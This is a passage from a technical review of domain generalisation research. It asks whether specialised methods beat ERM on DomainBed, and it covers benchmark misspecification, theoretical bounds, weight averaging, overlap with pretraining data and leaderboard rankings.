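However, the scores don't reflect the size of each win. MMD scores +2 on diversity shift, but it loses 4.3 percentage points on Terra Incognita, which puts its average accuracy 0.8 percentage points below ERM's. SagNet gains a point on PACS for a lead of 0.1 percentage points because ERM's standard error there is printed as 0.0. Without that point, SagNet would only tie with ERM. Only RSC has both a higher score and a higher average accuracy than ERM, and its average lead is about half a percentage point.

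The correlation scores of VREx and GroupDRO depend entirely on Coloured MNIST. On CelebA and NICO alone, ERM averages 79.7%, VREx and IRM 79.4%, and GroupDRO 79.3%. Methods designed to handle changing links therefore had no advantage on the two photographic datasets where links change most. This is evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that better datasets would have shown these methods to be better.

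The selection rules also differed. Ye and colleagues selected models with test-domain labels on Coloured MNIST and CelebA, a separate out-of-distribution validation set on NICO and Camelyon17, and training-domain validation on the other three. In DomainBed, IRM's large lead on Coloured MNIST also appeared only under oracle selection. The comparison shows that the searches found networks that relied less on colour, but a practitioner without test labels might not have selected them.

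*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) suggests why success on Coloured MNIST may not carry over to DomainBed's other datasets. The spurious signal in Coloured MNIST is simple and changes strongly between domains, whereas the shifts in the others tend to be subtle and involve many features at once. Even on a milder version of Coloured MNIST, IRM's lead over ERM shrank from 3 percentage points with 500 training examples (72.0% vs 69.0%) to 1 point with 2,000 (91.0% vs 90.0%).

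*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, a larger comparison covering 19 methods and more than 85,000 trained models, also found that the best method changes with the dataset and the shift. In many cases it found large gains over a standard ERM baseline, particularly from pretraining and augmentation. DomainBed uses both for every method, including ERM, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to.

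### Accuracy on the line

On many datasets, models that are more accurate on fresh data from the training domains are also more accurate in the test domain. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found this pattern in variants of the standard image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and in satellite and wildlife images. It held across architectures, hyperparameters, training set sizes and training lengths. The relationship was weaker on Camelyon17 and on some artificially corrupted images.

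The points usually lie close to a straight line only after a transformation. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts an accuracy into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, state the condition for every model $f$ as

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f))-a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f))\right|\le\epsilon$$

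"ID" stands for in-distribution, and $\epsilon$ is how far a model may be from the line. With $a=2$ and $\epsilon=0$, a model with 84.1% ID accuracy gets 69.1% in the test domain, and one with 97.7% gets 84.1%, so both lose accuracy but their ranking stays the same.

ERM is hard to beat on such a dataset because it directly targets training accuracy, which predicts test accuracy. A penalty that lowers training accuracy by removing a spurious feature would usually lower test accuracy too. On the reversed domain of Coloured MNIST, however, higher training accuracy goes with lower test accuracy.

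### When a test domain exposes a spurious feature

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that a benchmark with this pattern is unsuitable for measuring robustness to spurious correlations. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold.

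Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) explains the idea without the mathematics. A benchmark is misspecified if models that use every correlation in the training data still generalise well. Let $f_{\mathrm{all}}$ be the best model that uses every training correlation and $f_{\mathrm{inv}}$ the best one that uses only invariant features. At a minimum, the test domain must then satisfy

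$$R_{\mathrm{test}}(f_{\mathrm{inv}})<R_{\mathrm{test}}(f_{\mathrm{all}})$$

A benchmark can reward a model for ignoring a feature such as colour only if the feature's link to the label weakens past a break-even point in the test domain. In Coloured MNIST, shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every domain, while colour does so 85% of the time in training. If colour agrees with the label in a fraction $q$ of test images, shape beats it only when $q<0.75$. In a test domain with $q=0.78$, the link is weaker than in either training domain, but relying on colour still gives higher accuracy than relying on shape.

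The choice of training domains also matters. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) adds a fourth domain to Coloured MNIST. When colour agreed with the label in 70% of the new domain's images, the standard methods still did far worse on their worst domain than on a typical one. The gap was much smaller when colour usually disagreed with the label in the new domain, because training then included a reversed domain even when the original reversed domain was held out.

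Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts. Most of the datasets showed accuracy on the line, so the researchers judged them misspecified for this purpose. They list the few that pass and recommend looking for natural interventions, which are events such as a pandemic that change a link in the data without anyone designing them to.

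Stanford HAI describes a dataset in which many X-rays of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model could learn to detect the tube and then miss patients who had not yet been treated. A test set of untreated patients would expose this problem, but data from a second hospital with the same practices would not.

Stanford HAI also reports a warning against averaging over datasets, which applies to DomainBed. The reversed domain of Coloured MNIST is one of three domains in one of seven datasets, so it contributes 1/21 of the average. A method that gained 40 points over ERM there and tied with it everywhere else would lead by only 1.9 points on average.

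The argument has two limits. Accuracy on the line is a sign that a benchmark fails the conditions, but its absence does not prove that a benchmark meets them, because the line also disappears when a shift is so severe that every model fails. Whether a dataset is misspecified also depends on what it is meant to test. PACS may be a poor test of robustness to spurious links and still be a good test of coping with a new drawing style. The objection is therefore a stronger defence of IRM, VREx and GroupDRO than of SagNet, which is designed to handle changes of style but beat ERM on PACS by only 0.1 points in *OoD-Bench*.

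### The pattern depends on the models and images

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that earlier studies missed downward slopes because they compared too narrow a selection of models. They also reproduce plots from an earlier study by Wenzel and colleagues in which pairs of DomainBed domains behave very differently:

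| Pair of domains | Pattern across models |
|---|---|
| DomainNet, clip art and sketches | Test accuracy rises with in-distribution accuracy |
| PACS, sketches and photos | Similar in-distribution accuracy, widely varying test accuracy |
| DomainNet, infographics and quick drawings | Low test accuracy for every model |
| Terra Incognita, two camera locations | No clear trend |

Teney and colleagues ran their main experiment on Camelyon17. They took ten pretrained networks, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten random seeds for between one and ten epochs, or passes through the data. This gave 1,000 ERM classifiers. For nearly all of the ten networks, longer training raised in-distribution accuracy slightly and lowered accuracy at the unseen hospital. When they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the classifiers trained for ten epochs, this inverse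 correlation disappeared. They also found inverse correlations on four of five further datasets.

An audit can therefore miss a real trade-off if it mixes models that differ in many ways at once. It can also miss one that appears in only some of the test images if it pools them all, as Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues show with their OODSelect method. They train hundreds or thousands of models on the same training domains and record which test images each model classifies correctly. They then search for a subset of test images on which accuracy falls as in-distribution accuracy rises, and check the result on models not used in the search.

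| Dataset and test domain | Test images | Largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |
| VLCS, LabelMe | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Terra Incognita, location 46 | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Chest X-rays, a fifth hospital source | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |

On Terra Incognita, the correlation was 0.89 over all the test images and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000. The selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while many of the excluded ones were daylight pictures with the bobcat in the centre, as in the training data. On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the full set and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000.

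Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the images that most models misclassified had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the effect. Still, a search designed to find negative correlations can pick up more than spurious features. If an image of a dog is labelled "horse", for example, a weak model will sometimes match the wrong label by accident and a strong one almost never will. Mislabelled images would then produce a downward slope without any spurious feature. The conference abstract is also more cautious than the preprint's. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues first wrote that the positive correlation "is often" an artefact of aggregation, then changed this to "can be".

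These subsets show that DomainBed's averages may conceal a trade-off, although there is almost no sign of one in PACS. They do not show that any specialised method handles the trade-off better than ERM, because the models in the study varied in architecture, pretraining and hyperparameters, and nobody has yet reported how DomainBed's fourteen methods compare on the selected images.

### Why theory favours ERM

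ERM might also be hard to beat for reasons unrelated to these datasets. *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022), later retitled *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, gives an upper bound on how far ERM can fall short of the best available model. The bound applies when training and test domains are independent draws from one population of domains, and when the loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than the prediction does. The domains may differ in their inputs, their labelling rules or both.

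ERM selects a model from some class, and $f^*$ is the model in that class with the lowest average risk over the whole population of domains. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the average risk of ERM's model exceeds that of $f^*$. With $n$ training domains of $m$ examples each, the following holds with probability at least $1-2\delta$:

$$\Delta\le 2\left(\mathcal R_{mn}+\mathcal R_n+\sqrt{\frac{c}{mn}}+\sqrt{\frac{c}{n}}\right),\qquad c=\tfrac12\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

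$\mathcal R$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well models in the class can fit random noise. For typical classes, the terms with $mn$ shrink as the total number of examples grows, while the terms with only $n$ shrink as domains are added. Collecting more photographs in the same three styles therefore does not shrink the terms with only $n$.

Given enough domains, ERM approaches the best model in its class. Li, Gouk and Hospedales conclude that anyone who claims a better method should prove that it approaches that model faster, or make specific assumptions under which its models extrapolate to new domains.

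The bound explains much less about DomainBed itself. With three training domains and $\delta=0.05$, the last term alone contributes

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{6}}\approx1.57$$

The loss cannot exceed 1, so the bound holds however ERM performs. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 740 domains. The result is also only an upper limit on ERM's shortfall, so another method might need far fewer domains.

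The bound also doesn't guarantee a model free of spurious features, because $f^*$ is only the best model on average. Suppose colour reverses in a fraction $r$ of Coloured MNIST domains, so that predicting from colour is right 10% of the time in those domains and 85% of the time in the rest. Its average accuracy is $0.85(1-r)+0.10r$, which is higher than the 75% for shape whenever $r$ is below about 13%. Even with unlimited domains, ERM would then learn colour and fail in every reversed domain.

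For users who care about bad cases, Li, Gouk and Hospedales add a second bound. With probability $1-\kappa$, the risk in a new domain is at most the average risk plus $\sqrt{(1-\kappa)/\kappa}$ standard deviations of the risk across domains. If the average error is 20% and the standard deviation is 10 points, the error will be at most 50% in nine domains out of ten.

Models outside ERM's class can also outperform it. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) compares a model trained on pooled data with one that also receives a variable describing the domain. If the domain changes how features relate to the label, the pooled model has an unavoidable excess risk, which grows with the variance of that variable and with the size of the change. This is consistent with Li, Gouk and Hospedales, who compare ERM only with other models in the same class. To gain this advantage in an unseen domain, a model would have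 to infer the domain from its inputs. ARM and MTL try to do this, but both had lower average accuracy than ERM in DomainBed.

Li, Gouk and Hospedales also propose that methods differ mainly in how strongly they limit a model's complexity. They trained linear classifiers on features from a frozen network and varied only the strength of regularisation. On all the datasets they tried, the best regularisation for an unseen domain was stronger than the best for the training domains. Choosing the strength by leaving out one training domain at a time gave 45.4% accuracy on Terra Incognita, against 38.8% with training-domain validation, and 74.3% against 70.6% on PACS. On VLCS the two rules performed almost equally well.

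DomainBed found the opposite, with every method averaging lower accuracy under leave-one-domain-out selection. Li, Gouk and Hospedales blame DomainBed's small, noisy searches. That is plausible, but one regularisation setting is also much easier to tune than the many settings of a deep network. In another test, with two-layer networks, the checkpoints of one ERM run covered about the same range of accuracy as a collection of specialised methods, roughly six points on PACS, so when to stop training may matter as much as which method to use.

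### Locating the errors

Two methods can have the same test accuracy but fail for different reasons. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan and colleagues (2022) split the error into components to tell these failures apart. One component, classifier non-invariance, occurs when the network's features are good enough for the test domain but the classifier on top of them does not work there. They isolated this failure by holding the features fixed, and improved generalisation significantly, even with the most basic algorithms. So even when ERM and a specialised method have the same accuracy, one of them could have better features.

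They also conclude that features with the same distribution in every domain are neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. The 2021 preprint of *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* measures alignment by training a classifier to identify the domain from the features, then subtracting chance accuracy from the classifier's accuracy. A lower score means closer alignment. When the classes are balanced, the score for all classes together cannot exceed the average of the scores within each class, so features can look aligned overall even when their distribution within a class differs between domains, as colour does in Coloured MNIST.

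A measurement that revealed such failures without labels from the test domain would help. *ODP Bench* (2025) compares algorithms that predict how accurate a trained model will be on shifted data. Most ranked performance well on synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts, so they can't yet replace a labelled test domain.

### Is a mild shift the realistic case?

A defender of DomainBed can reply that its datasets are natural and that most users may meet only mild spurious links. Teney and colleagues summarise Mania and Sra's explanation of why accuracy on the line is so common. It should appear when examples are about as likely in the test domain as in training, and when a weaker model rarely classifies correctly what a stronger one gets wrong. If deployment usually meets these conditions, ERM's strong results are useful information, and a benchmark full of reversed links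 would mislead people about which method to use.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a related view, that a correlation which holds in aggregate is not spurious. They answer that, for example, a correlation between occupation and gender may persist in both training and test data and still harm the people it misdescribes. The dispute is partly about what to measure. Someone who cares about average accuracy should accept the colour rule when fewer than 13% of domains reverse it, but a hospital in a domain that reverses it would get a classifier that is wrong 90% of the time.

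Experiments can test other parts of the dispute. If the datasets caused the tie, specialised methods should pull ahead once a link weakens past its break-even point, whereas if the methods caused it, the tie should persist. A fair test needs a dataset with a known harmful shift, a selection rule that uses no test labels, and a reference model that shows better accuracy is possible, as the network trained on grey digits did for Coloured MNIST. The CelebA and NICO results come closest to such a test so far. They suggest that the methods are the cause, because IRM, VREx and GroupDRO gained no clear advantage on CelebA even when Ye and colleagues selected models with test labels.

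These datasets cannot show how often harmful shifts occur, because most benchmark builders choose domains that look different from one another. To estimate that frequency, researchers would have to sample hospitals, cameras or years from the places where people will use the model, identify the features it relies on, and count how often each feature's link to the label falls below break-even.

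## Have later methods beaten ERM, or have better pretrained networks?

Scores on DomainBed's datasets have risen a lot since 2021. On the five datasets where training starts from a pretrained network, ERM averaged 63.3% in the original study, and a later recipe that minimises the same loss averages 78.6%. The improvement came mainly from changes in training and from stronger pretrained networks. Little of it came from comparing the training domains with one another, which is how most of DomainBed's specialised methods try to beat ERM.

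### Averaging the weights

In *SWAD*, Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) kept ERM's loss and changed only which weights they used at the end of training. They looked for a flat minimum, a set of weights that can change slightly in any direction without raising the loss much. The loss is a somewhat different function of the weights in a new domain, so a network in the middle of a wide low-loss region should still do well there, while one at the edge may not. On PACS, they found that ERM's solutions lay near the edge of such a region.

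Their theory replaces the training risk with the worst risk within a distance $\gamma$ of the weights $\theta$:

$$\hat R^{\gamma}(\theta)=\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\gamma}\hat R(\theta+\Delta)$$

They prove that, with high probability, the risk in the test domain is below

$$\hat R^{\gamma}(\theta)+\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{e=1}^{m}\mathrm{Div}(P_e,P_{\mathrm{test}})$$

plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows. Div is twice the largest difference between the probabilities of any event in the two domains. Photos and sketches are easy to tell apart, so their divergence is close to its maximum of 2, and the second term is close to 1. The theorem assumes a loss of at most 1, so it guarantees almost nothing on PACS. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments.

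SWAD (stochastic weight averaging densely) averages the weights from every training step within a chosen period. The period starts when the validation loss first stops improving and ends when the loss stays at least 30% above its level at that point (20% on VLCS). Ordinary weight averaging uses fewer than ten snapshots, taken some epochs apart, which doesn't suit DomainBed because training on DomainNet lasts less than two epochs and networks overfit PACS within a few.

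With a ResNet-50, SWAD averaged 66.9% over the five datasets, 3.6 points more than DomainBed's ERM. Part of that lead came from longer training. Cha and colleagues tripled the number of steps on DomainNet, which alone raised ERM's accuracy there from 40.9% to 44.0%. When they reran ERM, it averaged 64.2% over the five datasets, so SWAD's lead under similar conditions was 2.7 points.

Better accuracy on the training domains does not fully explain the gain. In a separate experiment on PACS, ERM scored 96.6% on new images in the training styles and 85.3% on the unseen style. SWAD raised these to 97.7% and 87.1%. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, raised the first to 97.6% but lowered the second to 83.8%.

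SWAD uses domain labels only to put equal numbers of images from each domain into a minibatch. CORAL also uses them to match features, but its lead over ERM shrinks from 1.2 points (64.5% against 63.3%) to 0.4 (67.3% against 66.9%) when SWAD's weight averaging is added to both. Cha and colleagues did not retune CORAL for use with SWAD, so the combination might do slightly better with tuning.

### A stronger version of ERM

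*ERM++* also keeps ERM's loss but revisits choices that DomainBed had fixed for every method. It trains in two passes. The first pass finds how long to train. It divides the learning rate by ten whenever validation accuracy stops improving, and ends the third time this happens. The second pass retrains the network on the same schedule, with the validation images added to the training data.

The recipe starts from AugMix weights instead of the standard ImageNet ones. It first trains only the new last layer for a few hundred steps, because that layer's random initial values would otherwise disrupt the pretrained features. It lets the batch-normalisation layers adapt and averages the weights over the run. As in DomainBed, it uses domain labels only to balance the minibatches.

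With a ResNet-50 the result is 68.9%, which is 5.6 points above DomainBed's ERM and 4.7 above the rerun by Cha and colleagues. Removing one component at a time gives these averages:

| Component removed | Average over five datasets |
|---|---|
| None | 68.9% |
| Training the last layer first | 68.7% |
| Automatic training length | 68.4% |
| Adapting batch normalisation | 68.3% |
| Retraining with the validation images | 67.7% |
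| AugMix weights | 67.6% |
| Weight averaging | 65.9% |

Weight averaging matters most. (The PACS score without weight averaging is listed as 72.3%, probably a misprint for 82.3%, since only 82.3% agrees with the listed average.) Even with the standard ImageNet weights, the recipe beats the rerun ERM by 3.4 points, so better pretraining explains only a small part of the ResNet-50 gain.

Other methods also add less to ERM++, the stronger baseline, than to ERM. MIRO, which penalises changes from the pretrained network's features, adds 1.7 points to ERM but only 0.5 to ERM++. DiWA, which averages networks from many separate runs, adds 3.8 points to ERM and 0.4 to ERM++.

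Pretraining matters much more with a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. With a ViT-B, a standard mid-sized version, ERM++ averages 78.6% and the ERM baseline 61.1%. The 17.5-point difference is the source of the paper's claim of "over 15%". But this version of ERM++ starts from DINOv2, a network trained without labels on 142 million images. *ERM++* also tests the recipe with other starting weights:

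| Network and pretraining | ImageNet accuracy | Average over five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard ImageNet training | 76.1% | 66.6% |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 79.0% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-50, copied from two larger networks | 80.7% | 68.3% |
| ResNet-50, 600 epochs on ImageNet | 80.4% | 62.3% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet (1.4 million images) | 79.2% | 65.3% |
| ViT-B, larger ImageNet (14 million) | 85.1% | 67.5% |
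| ViT-B, CLIP (400 million images with captions) | 80.2% | 76.9% |
| ViT-B, DINOv2 (142 million) | 84.5% | 78.6% |

With ImageNet weights, the transformer does slightly worse than an ordinary ResNet-50, so the architecture does not explain the high scores. Changing only the transformer's weights from ImageNet to DINOv2 adds 13.3 points. ImageNet accuracy is also a poor guide to domain generalisation. The ResNet-50 trained for 600 epochs scores 4.3 points higher than the standard one on ImageNet but 4.3 points lower on the five datasets.

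### The strongest results of 2026

High scores in 2026 papers come mainly from methods built on CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. CLIP can classify an image "zero-shot", without further training, by comparing it with a short text for each class. *SHED* (2026) reports 87.7% on OfficeHome, compared with 82.4% for zero-shot CLIP, and an average gain of 9.2 points over zero-shot CLIP. CLIPCEIL, an earlier CLIP-based method, also scores 87.7% on OfficeHome.

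Some recent methods don't use the training domains. *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning* (2026) compares methods that use images from the training domains with methods that adapt only CLIP's text prompts. On PACS with a ViT-B/16, its method scores 1.2 points higher than an earlier prompt-based method on paintings and 0.8 points lower on sketches. A method that doesn't use the training domains cannot have learned from the differences between them, so its score is mostly evidence about CLIP.

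MESSI, the method in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026), does use domain labels. It has six small expert networks and a router that sets how much each expert contributes to a prediction. For each class, an expert aligns features only between the domains where the router relies on that expert. With DeiT-S/16, a small vision transformer, as the backbone, MESSI averages 66.2% over PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and DomainNet, compared with 61.9% for ERM with the same backbone.

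Their controls on PACS separate the effect of the alignment from that of the architecture. ERM scores 86.2%, the experts without alignment score 89.1%, and the full method scores 90.9%, so the architecture gains 2.9 points and the full method adds another 1.8. Aligning every pair of domains lowers the experts' score to 87.1%. Selective alignment alone gives 89.0%, no better than no alignment, and helps only when combined with two further terms that keep the routing decisive and spread the work across experts. Training takes about twelve times as long as ERM with a ResNet-50.

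With an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, the GENIE optimiser of Cho and colleagues averages 66.9% over the five datasets without using domain labels in its updates. SWAD reached the same average with the same kind of network in 2021, but it is missing from both of the GENIE paper's main comparison tables.

OfficeHome shows how much the starting network contributes to such scores:

| Method | Starting network | Score | Reference score in the same paper |
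|---|---|---|---|
| SHED | CLIP | 87.7% | 82.4% (zero-shot CLIP) |
| MESSI | DeiT-S/16 | 76.1% | 72.2% (ERM) |
| GENIE | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 69.7% | 67.6% (ERM with Adam) |

The three methods improve on their reference scores by 2.1 to 5.3 points, while the reference scores differ by 14.8. Zero-shot CLIP, with no training on OfficeHome, beats both methods that start from other networks.

### The ERM baseline still moves

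Papers that report a gain over ERM use different scores for ERM. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) copies DomainBed's 85.5% for PACS, along with its scores for the four individual styles. Nguyen and colleagues report 83.8% with a ResNet-50. Cho and colleagues use 84.2% and 85.5% in different tables of the same paper, so GENIE's 87.8% is a gain of 3.6 points in one comparison and 2.3 in the other.

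Behnam and Wang (2026) report the lowest figure in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*. Their method, SaCRL, considers three ways in which features, labels and domains might be statistically independent, and mainly penalises violations of whichever the data come closest to satisfying. They freeze a ResNet-18 and train only a small network on top of it, so that any difference between methods comes from the training objective.

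| Paper | Network | ERM on PACS |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | DeiT-S/16, fine-tuned | 86.2% |
| DomainBed | ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 85.5% |
| Cha and colleagues | ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 84.2% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 83.8% |
| Yu | ResNet-50, only the last layer trained | 67.3% |
| Behnam and Wang | ResNet-18, frozen | 62.2% |

SaCRL beats the frozen ERM by 2.1 points on PACS, 4.4 on VLCS and 3.1 on OfficeHome. Behnam and Wang chose SaCRL's penalty weight by oracle selection, and ERM has no such weight to tune. When they fine-tuned the whole network with photos held out, the advantage disappeared, with SaCRL at 95.0% and ERM at 95.1%.

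The fine-tuning check used three seeds and only photos, where SaCRL led by just 0.8 points with the frozen network, compared with 2.9 on sketches. Fine-tuning might remove the lead on sketches too, but the check didn't test that. SaCRL's best PACS average, 64.3%, is about 20 points below that of ordinary ERM with a fine-tuned ResNet-50, so the gain has no practical value on this dataset unless it remains after fine-tuning.

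A competing method's score can change more between papers than ERM's does. In DomainBed, CORAL leads ERM by about 1.3 points on the average of the four datasets that Nguyen and colleagues use. In their paper, ERM has almost the same average as in DomainBed, 59.8%, but CORAL drops from 61.0% to 58.1%, 1.7 points behind ERM. Both papers use the same benchmark and a ResNet-50, but they rank the two methods that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommended in opposite orders.

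### Has pretraining already shown the model the test domain?

If the sketches in PACS are held out, they aren't used in fine-tuning, but a pretraining set of hundreds of millions of web images almost certainly includes other sketches of dogs and guitars. The network's accuracy on the held-out sketches may then reflect how well pretraining covered sketches rather than how well the network generalised from photos, paintings and cartoons.

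*ERM++* looks for direct overlap between the datasets and pretraining data. The researchers took 200 images from each dataset and searched for the most similar image to each in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images that stands in for the data used to pretrain such networks. They then checked the matches by eye for duplicates. They found near-exact copies of 9% of the sampled images from PACS, 8% from OfficeHome and 7.5% from DomainNet, but none for VLCS, Terra Incognita, satellite images or tissue scans.

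Zero-shot CLIP follows roughly the same pattern. It scores 96.1% on PACS, over ten points more than DomainBed's fine-tuned ERM, but only 23.1% on Terra Incognita, 19.7% on the satellite images and 55.3% on the tissue scans. VLCS is an exception, at 82.4%, probably because its images are ordinary photographs of common things.

Overlap does not explain all of the gains, because a network can evidently also learn features during pretraining that are useful on quite unfamiliar images. DINOv2 weights improve ERM++ most on Terra Incognita, from 51.2% to 67.4%, though the search found no copies of its images. On the satellite images, ERM++ scores 54.8% with DINOv2 but only 48.2% with CLIP, almost the same as the 48.1% with a ResNet-50.

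### Training CLIP without drawings

Removing copies of the test images doesn't settle the question, because a network could still learn about sketches from other sketches. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore removed a whole domain from the training data in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). This "rendition domain" includes paintings, clip art, sketches and other images with simplified textures.

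They hand-labelled 19,000 images from a de-duplicated version of LAION-400M as natural, rendition or ambiguous, along with 1,000 from each of twelve test sets. They used most of the labelled LAION images to train classifiers to sort the rest of the dataset, and set the thresholds so that 98% of the images assigned to a domain belonged there. This gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They trained CLIP from scratch on various mixtures and tested it, without fine-tuning, on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong domain.

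| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural images | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web sample of the same size | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Same size, with 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

CLIP trained without renditions loses more than half its accuracy on renditions but none on natural images. In the third row, replacing 13 million natural images with renditions restores the accuracy, so the loss didn't happen merely because filtering made the data less varied. The ratio between the first two rows stayed about the same as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to hold for larger datasets.

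The rendition tests include five of DomainNet's six domains, so the result applies directly to DomainBed. Researchers had earlier removed close matches to the test images from CLIP's training data and found that CLIP still generalised well. The result changes how to interpret that finding, because at least 11 million renditions remained in the data.

ImageNet is much cleaner, but at least 0.4% of its training images, about 5,000 pictures, are renditions. DomainBed's original ResNet-50 was therefore trained on some drawings too. The experiment compares training sets and does not rank domain generalisation methods, so it does not show whether overlap favours some methods over others.

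### How rankings change with other pretrained weights

Yu addresses that question by first testing how much fine-tuning contributes compared with linear probing. Linear probing trains only the last layer and leaves the pretrained features unchanged, while fine-tuning updates the whole network. If accuracy in the test domain depended mostly on what the network learned from the training domains, fine-tuning should be clearly more accurate.

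Linear probing beats fine-tuning on OfficeHome, with 67.9% against 65.5%. On PACS, it is slightly better when photos are the test domain (97.7% against 97.4%) but much worse on sketches (45.9% against 77.1%). The closer a domain's images are to ImageNet by a standard measure of image similarity, the better linear probing usually does relative to fine-tuning. A method could therefore rank higher by preserving ImageNet features instead of learning anything from the training domains.

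The results change with a different pretraining method. MoCo-v2 learns from ImageNet images without their labels, by matching different views of the same image. With a MoCo-v2 ResNet-50, linear probing accuracy on OfficeHome falls to 43.4%, while fine-tuning reaches 57.3%. This pretraining still uses the ImageNet photographs, so it reduces the overlap without removing it. Training from scratch would remove it, but only DomainNet and NICO++ are large enough for that.

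Yu's other change is to score each trained model on more than one test domain. A single choice of hyperparameters then has to suit several domains at once, which makes it harder to gain an advantage by looking at test results. On one half of NICO++, oracle selection beat training-domain validation by 1.26 points with one test domain, 0.84 with two and 0.72 with three. In the leaderboards, Yu uses two test domains at a time for NICO++ and DomainNet and one for the smaller datasets.

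The leaderboards compare ten methods on PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, NICO++ and DomainNet. These are the averages and ranks for seven of them:

| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | ViT-B/16, MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 72.9% (1st) | 69.0% (1st) | 73.8% (1st) |
| CORAL | 70.9% (2nd) | 67.8% (3rd) | 71.9% (3rd) |
| Fishr | 70.2% (3rd) | 65.4% (8th) | 71.8% (6th) |
| SagNet | 70.2% (4th) | 65.2% (9th) | 71.2% (9th) |
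| ERM | 69.6% (6th) | 65.7% (6th) | 71.8% (5th) |
| RSC | 69.0% (7th) | 67.9% (2nd) | 72.0% (2nd) |
| MMD | 65.8% (10th) | 65.9% (5th) | 67.0% (10th) |

SWAD ranks first in all three columns, including when networks are trained from scratch, and beats ERM by 2.0 to 3.3 points. Fishr and SagNet fall behind ERM, and RSC rises from seventh to second.

Some of these changes in rank mean less than they seem to. With the transformer, the methods from second to seventh place are within 0.4 points of one another, and RSC, in second, beats ERM by only 0.2 points. MMD rose with MoCo-v2 because Yu gave it a lower range of penalty weights, without which its training loss would not fall. Its DomainNet score went from 23.4% to 39.3%.

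Most scores on the old leaderboard also come from earlier work, with 20 trials per search and 5,000 steps on DomainNet. The new leaderboards use 10 trials and 15,000 steps. The columns therefore differ in more than pretraining, and rerunning the first column under the new settings would have made the comparison cleaner.

Yu also compares each leaderboard with the ranking of methods trained from scratch. The rank correlation is 0.26 for the ImageNet-label leaderboard, 0.58 for MoCo-v2 and 0.60 for MoCo-v3. This supports the switch to pretraining without labels, but none of the three correlations is significant at the 5% level, which requires about 0.65 with ten methods.

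### Splitting the test data by how well pretraining covers it

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, keep the web-scale pretraining and divide the test images instead. They start every method from the same network, a ViT-B/16 version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M. Before any fine-tuning, they turn each test image $I$ and a text naming its true class $T$ into vectors, and measure how closely the two point in the same direction:

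$$\mathrm{alignment}(I,T)=\frac{\langle f_I(I),f_T(T)\rangle}{\|f_I(I)\|\,\|f_T(T)\|}$$

A high score means the network had already learned to connect such an image with its label. Images below 0.15, many of which have wrong labels, are discarded, as are those above 0.4, which often contain the class name as written text. The rest are divided at 0.21, where accuracy starts to climb. The score predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than an image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in LAION did, so having similar pictures in the pretraining data seems to matter less than how well the network learned from them.

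All methods train on the full training domains, and only the test images are divided. The upper bound in the last row comes from a model that also trains on labelled images from the test domain.

| Method | All test images | Well covered | Poorly covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| CORAL | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| ERM | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| SWAD | 72.2% | 78.6% | 51.1% |
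| Weight averaging (MPA) | 73.6% | 79.8% | 53.0% |
| MIRO | 75.0% | 81.7% | 52.4% |
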